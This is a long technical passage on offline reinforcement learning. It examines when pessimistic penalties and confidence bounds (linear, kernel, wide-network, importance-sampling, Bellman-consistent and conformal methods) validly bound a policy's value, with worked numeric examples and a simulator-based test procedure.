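The first term in their version is √λ alone, which is correct if ‖w‖ is at most 1. But their definition of a linear problem allows ‖w‖ to be as large as √d, so the norm has to stay in the formula.

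For example, a motor might have a speed setting x between 0 and 1 and an expected reward of (1−x)θ₁ + xθ₂. The features are (1−x, x), and the unknown weights w = (θ₁, θ₂) are the expected rewards at x = 0 and x = 1. Both are between 0 and 1, so ‖w‖ is at most √2. The log has 10,000 records at x = 0 and 100 at x = 1. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, Λ has 10,001 and 101 on its diagonal, and β is 1.41 + 4.80 = 6.21.

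| Setting x | Records | √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.62 |

A count-based penalty would be 1, the whole range, at both settings without records. The linear penalty is smaller at those two settings than at x = 1, which has 100 records, because their rewards depend mostly on the well-measured weight θ₁ or on an average of the two weights.

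The penalty is guaranteed to cover the error only if the assumption holds. If the motor resonates at half speed and the reward is 0.1 there but 0.9 at both ends of the speed range, the estimate at x = 0.5 is about 0.9. The error is then about 0.8, well above the penalty of 0.31. The assumption is false in this case, but the log contains no evidence against it.

When V is fitted to the same records, the limit on the bracket has to hold for every value function that the algorithm might have produced. Jin and colleagues prove that for K episodes of H steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 1, it is enough to take

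β = c d H √( ln(2dHK/δ) ),

where c is a constant that does not depend on the problem. Splitting the episodes into H parts, one for each step of the calculation, removes this dependence and reduces the factor d to √d, but each regression has only 1/H of the data. Their theorem does not give the value of c. Anyone who needs an actual number has to work through the proof to find it.

Count-based penalties are the special case of the linear penalty in which every state-action has its own feature, but the general multiplier β is much larger than necessary for a table. On the 64-state grid with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and 46,000 records for each of the 256 state-actions, the formula for β with fixed V gives about 685, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 21.5. The linear formula gives a larger value because its bound must hold for every combination of the 256 features, even though a table only requires a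 bound for each feature separately.

A better proof could reduce the multiplier but could not replace the square root. Jin and colleagues show that for any algorithm there is a linear problem and a dataset on which its expected loss is at least a fixed constant times the sum of these square roots along an optimal policy's path.

Hu and colleagues use their result to add records without rewards to a smaller set with rewards. The added records reduce the uncertainty about next states but not about rewards, so Hu and colleagues subtract a separate penalty from the predicted reward. Their proof covers the linear case. For networks, they replace the square root with the standard deviation of an ensemble and β with a constant k, and the proof no longer applies.

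### Kernels and the size of the target function

A kernel method is a linear method that can use infinitely many features. The kernel k(x,x′) is the inner product of two inputs' features, and a function's kernel norm ‖f‖ is the length of its weight vector. Without noise, the error bound holds with certainty and takes a few lines to derive.

Let f be the true function and f̂ the smoothest function, in the sense of the smallest norm, that passes through all the records. Its prediction is a weighted sum of recorded values, f̂(x) = Σwᵢ f(xᵢ). Since f is linear in the features, f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩, and therefore

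f(x) − f̂(x) = ⟨ f, φ(x) − Σwᵢφ(xᵢ) ⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖f‖ times the length of the vector on the right. The square of that length is

s(x)² = k(x,x) − k(x,X) k(X,X)⁻¹ k(X,x),

which is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with kernel k. So

| f(x) − f̂(x) | ≤ ‖f‖ × s(x).

The standard deviation s(x) measures how much of the new input's feature vector the recorded inputs cannot reproduce, and the norm measures how much the function could depend on that part.

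We can also tighten the bound, because the records already account for part of the norm. Since f − f̂ is orthogonal to everything the records determine, we can replace ‖f‖ with √(‖f‖² − ‖f̂‖²). In the earlier example of an ensemble with a single record, the recorded value was 1, the kernel between the two inputs was 0.8, the prediction at the new input was 0.8 and the spread was 0.6. Here ‖f̂‖ is 1. If we know that ‖f‖ is at most 1.12, the true value lies within 0.3 of the prediction, between 0.5 and 1.1. If ‖f‖ can be as large as 1.67, the true value can be anywhere from 0 to 1.6, even though the spread is still 0.6.

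When rewards change from dollars to cents, the norm ‖f‖ and the error both grow by a factor of 100, so the bound remains valid. Ensemble spread lacks this scaling because the infinite-width formulas of Zanger and colleagues and of Ghasemipour and colleagues have no term equivalent to ‖f‖.

The norm also explains why a novelty score can be right for one reward function and useless for another. In the control panel with 20 switches, let the kernel between two settings be 0.8 raised to the number of switches that differ. A reward that is 1 if one particular switch is on and 0 if it is off has a norm of about 4.5. A reward that is 1 if an even number of switches are on and 0 otherwise has a norm of about five billion. For the same log, s(x) is the same under both rewards. A penalty based on an assumed norm of at most 5 is therefore valid for the first reward, but its proof doesn't cover the second.

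Data can show that an assumed norm is too small but never that it is large enough. f̂ has the smallest norm of any function that fits the records, so its norm is a lower limit on ‖f‖. If a log contains only zeros, this limit is zero, although f may be very rough between the records.

Noise adds a second term. With ridge regression in place of exact interpolation, the derivation for linear problems carries over:

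| f(x) − f̂(x) | ≤ s_λ(x) × ( ‖f‖ + N/√λ ).

Here s_λ(x) is the posterior standard deviation for noise of variance λ, and N is the same noise term as before. Jin and colleagues limit N using the information gain G, which measures how much a set of inputs could reveal about the function under a given kernel. It takes over the role of the number of features. They assume that the true update of every bounded value function has a norm of at most R_Q × H. After splitting the data among the H steps, a sufficient multiplier is approximately

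H √( 2λR_Q² + 2G + 4 ln(H/δ) ),

apart from a small term that is about 2/H under the square root. The penalty is this multiplier times s_λ(x)/√λ.

Suppose H = 10, λ = 1, G = 50 and δ = 0.05. The multiplier is about 111 if R_Q is 1, and about 1,420 if R_Q is 100. No value exceeds 10, so the penalty improves on the trivial bound only where s_λ(x) is below 0.09 if R_Q is 1, or below 0.007 if R_Q is 100. The kernel and the recorded inputs determine s_λ(x), and the kernel also determines G, but R_Q is a property of the environment that someone has to supply.

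### From kernels to very wide networks

The neural tangent kernel governs training in the infinite-width limit, and its features are the gradients g(x) of the untrained network's output with respect to its weights. We can therefore replace φ with g and compute √(gᵀΛ⁻¹g) for a real network. NeuralUCB, a 2020 algorithm for learners that can still collect data, adds a multiple of this quantity as an exploration bonus. NeuraLCB, its counterpart for fixed datasets, subtracts a multiple of it instead.

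The computation is expensive because Λ has a row and a column for every weight. For a network with a million weights it has a trillion entries. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2023), in *VIPeR*, avoid computing it. Their method works backwards from the last step of an episode, and at each step it does the following:

1. Set the target for each record to its reward plus the current value estimate at the next state.
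2. Make M copies of these targets and add fresh normal noise with standard deviation σ to every target in every copy.
3. Train one network on each copy, with a penalty for moving away from a randomly shifted version of the starting weights.
4. Use the smallest of the M predictions, limited to the possible range, as the estimate at each state-action.

Adding noise to the training targets lets an ensemble measure uncertainty. In linear regression with λ close to 1, noise of standard deviation σ in the targets and starting weights adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ√(gᵀΛ⁻¹g) to the prediction at x. If σ is at least as large as the valid multiplier, one standard deviation is a valid penalty. Each network's prediction falls at least that far below the average with probability 0.16. The smallest of M predictions fails to do so with probability 0.84^M, which must be small enough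 that the penalty is likely to hold at every state-action and step at once.

On the 64-state grid with ten steps and a failure probability of 0.05, that takes 63 networks per step. The number of networks grows only with the logarithm of the number of state-actions. Nguyen-Tang and Arora mention 10⁸² state-actions, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, as a possible size, and 1,124 networks per step would be enough for that many.

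Unlike the members of an ordinary deep ensemble, all these networks start from the same weights, with an output of zero everywhere, and the theorem prescribes the scale of the noise:

σ = 1 + √λ B + (H+1) √( d̃ ln(1 + K′/λ) + 2 + 2 ln(3H/δ) ).

K′ is the number of episodes used for each step. The effective dimension d̃ measures how many directions the recorded inputs occupy under the kernel. B limits the complexity of the true updates. Any function within this limit has a kernel norm of at most B, so √λB has the same role as √λ‖w‖ in the linear penalty.

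The lowered estimates also serve as shared targets for the step before, which can backfire in an ordinary ensemble. If the theorem's conditions hold, the result is still a lower bound, because the penalty at each step exceeds the error of a regression on those lowered targets.

### What the network theorem assumes

Nguyen-Tang and Arora's guarantee requires all of the following:

- For every value function in the permitted range, the true Bellman update is a function that an infinitely wide two-layer network can represent within the limit B.
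- The network has two layers with ReLU units. Training changes only the first layer, and all inputs have length 1.
- The width is at least some high-order polynomial in the number of episodes, the number of steps, the input dimension, B, the effective dimension, λ and the failure probability.
- Training uses gradient descent on all the records at once, with a step size of at most a constant over λ + K′, and a number of training steps that grows slightly faster than K′.
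- Each step of the episode uses a separate part of the data.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora call the assumption about B mild because the functions that satisfy it for some finite B can approximate any continuous function. This is true but does not help anyone choose B. The parity reward on the control panel also has a finite norm. The penalty depends on the value of B, and a dataset cannot provide an upper limit on B for the same reason that it cannot provide one on a kernel norm.

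The theorem gives the required width only as a polynomial, without its degree or constants. If the width grew with the fourth power of the number of episodes, 1,000 episodes would require 10¹² hidden units even with a constant of 1. The widest networks that Ghasemipour and colleagues tried had 32,768. The theorem does not apply to the networks in the bandit experiments with VIPeR, because they had two hidden layers of 64 units and used the Adam optimiser, and none of the experiments split the data.

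The prescribed noise is also very large. With H = 10, K′ = 1,000, δ = 0.05, λ = 1, an effective dimension of 50 and B = 10, σ is about 220, for targets that lie between 0 and about 10. If B is 1,000, σ is about 1,210. The limit on the loss multiplies σ by a further factor of about 6.5 on the 64-state grid. With B = 10, that limit would fall below the trivial limit of 10 only with millions of records in every direction that the optimal policy uses.

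The experiments support the algorithm but do not test the bound, because Nguyen-Tang and Arora measured the reward obtained and not how often the penalty exceeded the error. They used single-decision problems, with two artificial reward functions and one based on recognising handwritten digits. Of the methods they compared, the algorithm came closest to the best achievable reward, and in a test with 1,000 records it did better as M rose from 1 to 200. NeuraLCB, which computes the theoretical square root directly, did not always beat a cruder version that keeps only the diagonal of Λ. Nguyen-Tang and Arora take this as a reason to doubt how useful uncertainty based on the tangent kernel is in practice.

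In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023), Huang, Lam and Zhang train one auxiliary network to cancel the variation due to random starting weights, then use resampling to estimate the variation due to the data. This gives a confidence interval from as few as four trained networks, without requiring a limit like B. The theory again relies on the tangent kernel, and the coverage is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. An uncertainty quantifier has to hold with its stated probability for the dataset at hand, and this interval is not guaranteed to do so for any given number of records.

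### Features that the network learns

The theorems for wide networks assume a fixed kernel, but real networks change their features during training. Part of the linear theory still applies if the designer splits the data. The designer trains a network on one half of the records, freezes its last hidden layer, and uses that layer's outputs as φ in a ridge regression on the other half. The regression can treat the features as known because the second half played no part in choosing them. The value function V must also come from the first half.

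What remains is the assumption that the true update is linear in the learned features. Suppose it is only approximately so, and the best linear function of the features is within ε of the true update everywhere. Each record's outcome then contains an extra error of at most ε. Carrying this through the derivation gives

error ≤ β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) + ε × ( 1 + Σ |φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ| ).

The sum runs over the records in the second half, and anyone with the features can calculate it. For the motor, the sum is just under 1 at every setting, so the additional penalty is about 2ε. With the resonance at half speed, the best straight line is the constant 0.5, which is off by 0.4 at each of the three speeds. This makes ε 0.4 and the additional penalty about 0.8, which would cover the error at half speed.

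The bound holds for any trained network, whatever its width or optimiser. But it requires ε, the largest gap over all state-actions, including those with no records. If a network has learned to ignore vibration because vibration never mattered in the log, ε can be as large as the whole range of values. By Barber's argument, ε can't be estimated from the data alone, because any finite log is compatible with an environment that departs from the straight line wherever there are no records. Repeated state-actions can show the average size of the departure over the inputs in the log, but that average doesn't bound ε.

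The following table sets out what each penalty requires.

| Penalty | Assumption about the true update | Computable from the data and settings | Someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Jin and colleagues) | Linear in known features | The square root and the number of features | A limit on the weights, and the constant c from the proof |
| Kernel (Jin and colleagues) | Limited kernel norm | The posterior standard deviation and the information gain | The limit on the norm |
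| Wide network (Nguyen-Tang and Arora) | Within the limit B for an infinitely wide network | The effective dimension and the number of networks | B, and a sufficient width |
| Learned features with split data | Within ε of linear in those features | The square root and the sum over records | ε and a limit on the weights |

### Whether the claim of 2020 still holds

In 2020, Buckman and colleagues knew of no valid bound for neural networks except the trivial one. In 2022, Ghasemipour and colleagues wrote that provably correct uncertainty estimates were still limited to very simple environments, typically those with finitely many states or linear structure.

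Nguyen-Tang and Arora's method gives a nontrivial bound if the network is wide enough and B is correct. Its penalty then holds at every state-action pair with a stated probability and shrinks as data accumulate. A neural network can therefore have a valid penalty, but only if the complexity of the true Bellman updates is limited. Linear and kernel methods need the same kind of limit.

Buckman and colleagues judged that the existing techniques were not principled enough, and this still holds for those in common use. Ordinary ensembles, dropout and novelty scores contain no such limit, and their multipliers come from tuning. The theorem does not justify them, because it requires a noise level that depends on B and networks far wider than those in the accompanying experiments. The split-data penalty can give a bound for a network of ordinary size, but whoever uses it has to defend a value of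 ε from knowledge of the environment. An engineer may be able to do that for a motor whose physics is well understood, but it is hard to see where the value would come from for a network that takes camera images as input.

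## Bounding a policy's value without bounding every Bellman error

A valid penalty at every state-action is sufficient but not necessary to bound a policy's value. The error in the value is a sum of Bellman errors over the policy's visits, and errors of opposite sign cancel. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a network predicts 5 for two states whose true updates are 4 and 6. If a policy splits its ten discounted visits evenly between them, its value estimate is exact. Any valid penalty is at least 1 in both states, so it lowers the estimate by at least 10. Several methods avoid this reduction by bounding the sum of the errors or the value itself.

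### Reweighting recorded returns

Importance sampling needs no value function. It needs a log of whole trajectories, each a sequence of states, actions and rewards collected by a known policy b. To evaluate another policy π, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, take the return R of each trajectory (its discounted sum of rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) and multiply it by the ratio of the trajectory's probabilities under the two policies:

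X = R × [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)].

The probabilities of the next states are the same under both policies and cancel, so X can be computed without a model of the environment. If b has some chance of taking every action that π might take, the expected value of X equals the value of π. Otherwise the expected value of X is lower, so a lower bound on it is still a valid lower bound on the value of π. π can be any network that assigns probabilities to actions. The action probabilities of b must also be known, which is realistic when software chose the actions but rarely when doctors did.

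A concentration inequality turns the average of X into a bound. For n trajectories with X between 0 and m, Hoeffding's inequality in its one-sided form gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

value ≥ average of X − m × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The difficulty is that m can be very large. Suppose b picks one of two actions at random and π always takes a particular one. Each ratio is then 2 or 0. After 20 steps, the weight is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 for the roughly one in a million trajectories that match π at every step, and 0 for all others. At δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.1 requires about 165 trillion trajectories. Maurer and Pontil's variance-based inequality still requires nearly a billion if every matching trajectory has a return of 1.

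Thomas and colleagues reduce the cost by capping X. Replacing X with Y = min(X, c) can only lower its mean, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the policy value. With v the sample variance of Y, their bound is

value ≥ average of Y − √( 2v ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)).

The cap must not depend on the trajectories used to compute the bound, so they choose the cap using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest. They tested this on a simplified task of driving a car up a hill in 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but among 100,000 trajectories the largest was about 316 and the average was 0.191. The best cap was around 100.

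| Inequality | 95% lower bound on the value |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which depends on the largest observed outcome | 0.055 |
| Capped version of Maurer and Pontil | 0.154 |

Capping the weights works when moderate weights make up most of the average. It fails in the two-action example, where every nonzero weight is 2²⁰ and a cap of 100 shrinks a mean of 1 to about 0.0001.

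A second test used a simulator of website visitors fitted to a large company's data. In each trajectory, a policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one 0.086. Two million trajectories from the old policy gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077 for the new one, barely enough to show an improvement.

With continuous actions, the weights are ratios of probability densities and may have no upper limit. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) therefore uses the mean squared weight D instead of the range. For returns between 0 and 1, the margin is √( (1−δ)D / (δn) ). If both policies choose actions from normal distributions, D is finite only when the new policy's variance is less than twice the old one's. The paper states this condition for standard deviations instead of variances, which is too lenient. If the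 variances are equal and the means differ by half a standard deviation in every state, D is 148 after 20 steps, and a margin of 0.1 at δ = 0.05 takes about 280,000 trajectories. If the means differ by a full standard deviation, the same margin takes about 920 billion. This method cannot evaluate a policy that outputs one exact action in each state, because a continuous b almost never takes that action.

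The bound holds for a policy fixed in advance. Using the same trajectories to choose the policy brings back the optimizer's curse. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an algorithm that returns a policy below a chosen performance level with probability at most δ. Repeated use weakens this guarantee. In *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, Thomas (2017) corrected the limit on the probability of a failure in k rounds from 2δ to kδ. At δ = 0.05, this limit reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

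*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes an estimator that combines importance weights with a learned value function. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a strict confidence interval for this estimator, but the paper says that such intervals are usually too pessimistic and that people use normal approximations in practice. These approximations are reliable only once the log is large enough to include the rare, large weights. In the two-action example, 91% of logs with 100,000 trajectories contain none of these weights.

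### Keeping every value function that fits the data

Importance sampling becomes expensive because it ignores the structure that trajectories share. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use that structure by searching a class F of candidate value functions, for example all the functions that a certain network can represent. For a policy π and a candidate f, let f(s′,π) be the average of f at the next state over the actions of π. They calculate

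mismatch(f) = average of [f(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π)]² − min over g in F of the average of [g(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π)]².

The first average contains the squared Bellman error of f plus noise from the random next states. The second estimates that noise if F contains the true update of f, because the best g will then be close to that update. The difference therefore estimates the mean squared Bellman error without two next states from the same state-action.

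The method keeps every f whose mismatch is at most a threshold ε. The lowest value that any of these functions gives to the starting state is the lower bound for π, and the algorithm returns the policy with the highest lower bound. The proof makes two assumptions, both of which may hold approximately:

- Realisability: for every candidate policy, F contains the policy's true value function.
- Completeness: for every candidate policy and every f in F, F also contains the true Bellman update of f.

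If the true value function is among those kept, the lowest kept value cannot exceed the true value. When realisability is exact, the following threshold keeps it with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε = 139 × Vmax² × ln( |F| |Π| / δ ) / n,

where Vmax is the largest possible value, |F| the number of candidate functions and |Π| the number of candidate policies.

For the machine whose log has ten runs and no breakdown, a candidate is a number v, the value of running a working machine. Its mismatch is (1 − 0.1v)², and the method keeps v if this is at most ε, so the lowest kept value is 10 × (1 − √ε). This is a valid lower bound only if √ε is at least 0.474, the Bellman error at the true value of 5.26. The method therefore still needs a bound on the error, but one number is enough for the whole problem. With ten records, the formula gives an ε so large that the method keeps every value from 0 to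 10, and the lower bound is 0.

This can be tighter than a pointwise penalty, which allows for the worst-case error at every state-action pair at once, even if no single function in F could produce all those errors. In linear problems with few actions, Xie and colleagues' method needs fewer records than Jin and colleagues' penalty by a factor of about d, the number of features.

But the threshold is large for networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent at most 2^(32,000,000) functions. With Vmax = 10 and a single policy, ε is then about 308 billion divided by n, so limiting the mean squared mismatch to 1 would take about 308 billion records. Counting functions is a crude measure of complexity. A finer measure could reduce this number considerably, but it would need a proof for the network in question.

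The search is also hard because it has to find, for every policy, the lowest starting value among all the functions kept, and checking whether to keep a function requires another minimisation over F. Gradient descent on a network may miss the lowest starting value, making the reported bound too high, and the bound may then exceed the true value. Missing the best g in the second minimisation is safer, since it only makes the mismatch look smaller and keeps more functions.

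Xie and colleagues consider the search intractable and offer a practical version. It chooses f to minimise f's starting value plus λ times its mismatch, then shifts the policy towards actions with high f. Its guarantee requires solving the minimisation, which is straightforward for linear functions. For general classes, the statistical error shrinks as n^(−1/5) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 32 times as much data instead of four times. They left benchmark tests to future work.

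### Intervals from test functions and resampling

The need for completeness comes from squaring the error. Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the square. For a candidate Q, let t = Q(s,a) − r − γQ(s′,π) at each record. The noise in t averages to zero, so the average of t multiplied by any test function f(s,a) estimates the average Bellman error weighted by f. They keep every Q that satisfies, for all f in a chosen class,

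| average of f × t | ≤ √( (ρ/n) × (average of f² + λ) ).

The interval runs from the lowest to the highest starting value among the functions kept. The number ρ grows with the logarithms of the class sizes and of 1/δ, and λ limits the influence of test functions that the data barely cover.

The ideal test function is the ratio of π's visit frequencies to the frequencies in the data. It weights the records to match π's visits, so the weighted average of the Bellman errors becomes the sum that determines the value error. If the two states with errors of 1 and −1 each supply half the records, this ratio is constant and the errors cancel, as they should.

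The proof doesn't require completeness, but it does require the class to contain some Q whose Bellman errors average to zero both when weighted by each test function and along π's visits. A poor choice of test functions widens the interval without making it invalid. But the ideal ratio depends on where π goes, which nobody knows exactly, and the theorem doesn't specify the constants in ρ and λ.

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) builds a similar set from a kernel-based measure of the Bellman error. It searches only functions whose kernel norm is below a limit, which the user again has to supply. Zanette and Wainwright note that this earlier work proves the intervals valid but does not bound their width.

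*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a distributionally robust estimate, the policy's lowest value over a range of possible environments, as a lower confidence bound. The paper proves that no other estimator in the same class gives a less conservative bound at the same failure rate of about e^(−ρT), where ρ is a chosen constant and T is the amount of data. This rate is asymptotic, so it does not give an exact failure probability for a particular log.

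Bootstrapping is easier to apply to networks. Fitted evaluation estimates a policy's value by training a network with repeated Bellman updates. To get a lower confidence limit, one resamples whole trajectories with replacement, refits the network on each resample and takes, say, the 5th percentile of the resulting values. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) does this with learned models of the environment and calls its bounds approximate. It cites earlier work in which bootstrapping importance-weighted returns needed about a tenth as much data as using concentration inequalities.

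This saving means giving up the guarantee, because the percentile can be trusted only with enough data and only if the fitted values converge to the right answer. Resampling also cannot add events missing from the log, so the interval for the machine with no recorded breakdowns is the single number 10.

### When good coverage and a correct class are not enough

A larger network does not make completeness easier to satisfy. Adding functions to F makes it more likely that F contains the true value function, but F must then also contain the update of every added function. Two papers prove that realisability and good data alone are not enough in general.

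Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, consider tasks of H steps with rewards between −1 and 1 and d known features, under these conditions:

- For every policy, the true value function is linear in the features at every step.
- Every feature vector has length at most 1, and the records at each step are independent draws from a distribution whose feature covariance matrix has a smallest eigenvalue of 1/d. This is the highest value possible, so the data cover every direction equally.

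Even so, for any algorithm there is an environment in which it needs on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate the value of any policy to within a constant error with probability at least 0.9.

In an example with d = 8 and H = 20, each step has four ordinary states and one special state. The log contains only ordinary states, with both actions taken equally often. The special state's feature vector is the sum of four ordinary ones divided by 2, which keeps its length at 1. Since values are linear in the features, its value is twice that of an ordinary state under the first action. That action earns nothing before the last step and leads to the next special state, so values double with each step back from the end. The task starts in a special state, whose value is therefore 2²⁰ times the mean reward in the last step's ordinary states.

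A starting value of 1 instead of 0 therefore corresponds to a mean reward of about one millionth instead of 0. The individual rewards are 1 or −1, and nothing else in the log differs between the two cases, so telling them apart takes on the order of 4²⁰ records, or about a trillion.

This result does not apply to the linear penalty of Jin and colleagues because they also assume that the rewards are linear in the features. In the example behind this result, the rewards before the last step are zero in all ordinary states but can be positive in the special ones. Wang and colleagues show that an exponential number of samples would not be needed if either completeness held or the data differed little enough from what the policy visits.

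*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem persists under a much stronger coverage condition called concentrability, so missing special states cannot explain it. Under this condition, no policy, at any step, makes any state-action more than C times as likely as it is in the data. The paper's first theorem applies to any γ between ½ and 1 and any limit S ≥ 9 on the number of states. It uses two actions, C of at most 16 and a class of two functions that contains the true value function of every policy. Any algorithm with fewer than c × S^(1/3) records has an expected loss of at least c′/(1−γ) in some environment, where c and c′ are fixed constants. For 10⁸² states, S^(1/3) is about 2 × 10²⁷.

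The proof uses data that include states no policy can reach. Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage, and the extra states do harm by creating spurious correlations with the reachable ones. A log collected by running policies cannot contain unreachable states, so a second theorem covers data from a mixture of distributions that policies produce. For C of at least 64, the number of records needed is at least a constant times the smallest of

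S^(1/3)/(ln S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)).

This obstacle is weaker when coverage is good. The middle term is 4 at C = 64 but more than a million at C = 640.

Both theorems concern policy learning, though Foster and colleagues say that the first construction extends to evaluation. All these lower bounds are worst cases, and a particular problem may be much easier. But the bounds show that a large enough network and a well-covered dataset can't by themselves justify a value bound. Zanette and Wainwright's intervals are consistent with this because they are narrow only if the user supplies suitable test functions, which are additional knowledge about the problem.

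### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an interval around the output of any network without assumptions about a function class. Suppose a network v̂ predicts the return G from a starting state s. Take n trajectories from the same policy that played no part in training, and compute the score |G − v̂(s)| for each. If these trajectories and a new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 (leaving ties aside). It is therefore no larger than the k-th smallest recorded score with probability k/(n+1). Let k be (1−α)(n+1), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest score. Then

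P( v̂(s) − q ≤ G ≤ v̂(s) + q ) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 trajectories and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. A poor network makes q large but leaves the coverage intact.

The interval covers one future return, whereas the policy's value is the expected return. A tenth of working machines break on their first run and return 1, so a 95% lower limit on the return cannot be above 1, even if the network predicts the value of 5.26 exactly. The lower limit can also exceed the policy's value. If a policy returns 10 with probability 0.96 and 0 otherwise, an interval containing only 10 covers 96% of returns, but the value is 9.6.

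When returns lie between 0 and Vmax, lower limits on returns also give a lower bound on the policy's average value over starting states. Returns fall below their limits with probability at most α, and each shortfall is at most Vmax, so the average value is at least the average lower limit minus α × Vmax. For the machine, that is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This bound holds only on average over calibration datasets, so it has no stated probability of holding for the log at hand.

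Coverage is also an average over starting states. If 5% of patients have a rare condition, the intervals can fail for every one of them while covering everyone else.

A change of policy breaks exchangeability, because the new trajectory comes from a different distribution than the recorded ones. Importance weights can correct for this. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves coverage of at least 1 − α minus the error in the estimated weights. But weighting whole trajectories reintroduces the factor of a million after 20 steps.

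Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, shorten the product. They add up k observed rewards and complete the return with a draw from a learned model of later returns. With a ratio of 2 per step and k = 5, the product is at most 32. They then sample the calibration records according to estimated weights, which also correct for differences between recorded and new starting states. As the calibration set grows, coverage is at least

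1 − α − ½ × (average weight error) − √( 2Lγ^k W ),

where L is the highest density of the return and W measures how far the learned return distribution is from the true one. If L = 0.5, W = 0.1, γ = 0.8 and k = 5, the last term is 0.18, so a nominal 90% interval has a guarantee of only 72% even with perfect weights. The simulations did better, with coverage near 90% on small problems where the new policy differed modestly from the old one. Intervals taken directly from the learned return distribution covered too few returns.

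These intervals are for a policy fixed in advance. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that using conformal intervals to select a policy invalidates their coverage, since the choice depends on the calibration data. Their method starts from a policy π₀ whose risk is known to be acceptable and limits how far an optimised policy π₁ can depart from it. The limited policy takes each action with probability proportional to

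min( π₁(a|x), β × π₀(a|x) ),

where x is the situation. Starting from small β, the method raises the limit as long as a weighted estimate of the loss, with an allowance for the worst possible new outcome, stays at or below the tolerance α. For losses between 0 and 1 and α below one half, the expected loss is then at most α + (1−α)e, where e measures how much replacing one calibration record changes β. With α = 0.1 and e = 0.05, the limit is 0.145. The theorem assumes exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues have to approximate in practice.

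The loss is for a single round, such as whether a proposed molecule is infeasible, and the guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration data. The paper shows how to choose a policy while keeping a conformal guarantee, but it does not bound the policy's long-run value.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) applies conformal calibration inside an offline learning algorithm. The method holds out some records, measures the gap |r + γV(s′) − V(s)| on each, and takes a high quantile q of these gaps. It then divides the ensemble spread at each state by q and learns more cautiously where the result is large. Upadhyay describes q as a scale factor rather than a guarantee for each state, and says that coverage holds only at the moment of calibration because the networks keep changing. The coverage also applies to gaps on recorded transitions, and these gaps include the randomness of the next state.

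Dividing by q has an odd effect: the worse the value function fits the held-out records, the smaller the scaled uncertainty.

The scaling may still be useful in practice. UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine simulated locomotion tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it extends and 92.9 for the ensemble method EDAC. Without the division by q, the score on one hopping task fell from 59.3 to 16.1 in a single training run. But the algorithm also subtracts a multiple of the unscaled spread from its value targets, and Upadhyay had to choose that multiple separately for each task.

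## Testing and using a penalty that has no proof

Even when no theorem guarantees that a penalty exceeds the error, researchers can measure how often it does in an environment where the true values are available.

### A test procedure

A simulator similar to the real task can supply the true values, provided that the tester can reset it to any chosen state. The test has five steps:

1. Generate a dataset of the same size as the real log, using a policy like the one that produced the log.
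2. Fit the value function and the penalty exactly as for real use. Fix every setting beforehand, including the multiplier and the length of training.
3. Train a policy on the penalised estimates.
4. Run this policy. At a sample of the state-actions it visits, reset the simulator, repeat the action many times, and average the reward plus γ times the fitted value at the next state. The distance between this average and the estimated update approximates the Bellman error.
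5. Run the policy from the start many times and average the discounted returns, which approximates its true value.

The tester then records how often the penalty is at least as large as the Bellman error, how large both are, and whether the penalised estimate is below the policy's true value. Comparing these results with the same measurements for a policy chosen in advance, such as the one that collected the data, shows how much optimising against the penalty reduces coverage.

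An uncertainty quantifier is supposed to hold with a stated probability over datasets, so testing a penalty on one dataset is not enough. If a penalty failed at some state-action in 5% of datasets, the chance of seeing no failures in 59 datasets would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Supporting a 95% claim with 95% confidence therefore requires at least 59 datasets without a failure, and the evidence covers only the state-actions that the tester checked.

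Step 4 also needs enough repetitions. For the machine that breaks down in one run out of ten, the outcome of a single run has a standard deviation of 1.42. With ten repetitions, the standard error of the average is 0.45, about as large as the Bellman error of 0.47 that the test is meant to detect. With 1,000 repetitions, the standard error falls to 0.045.

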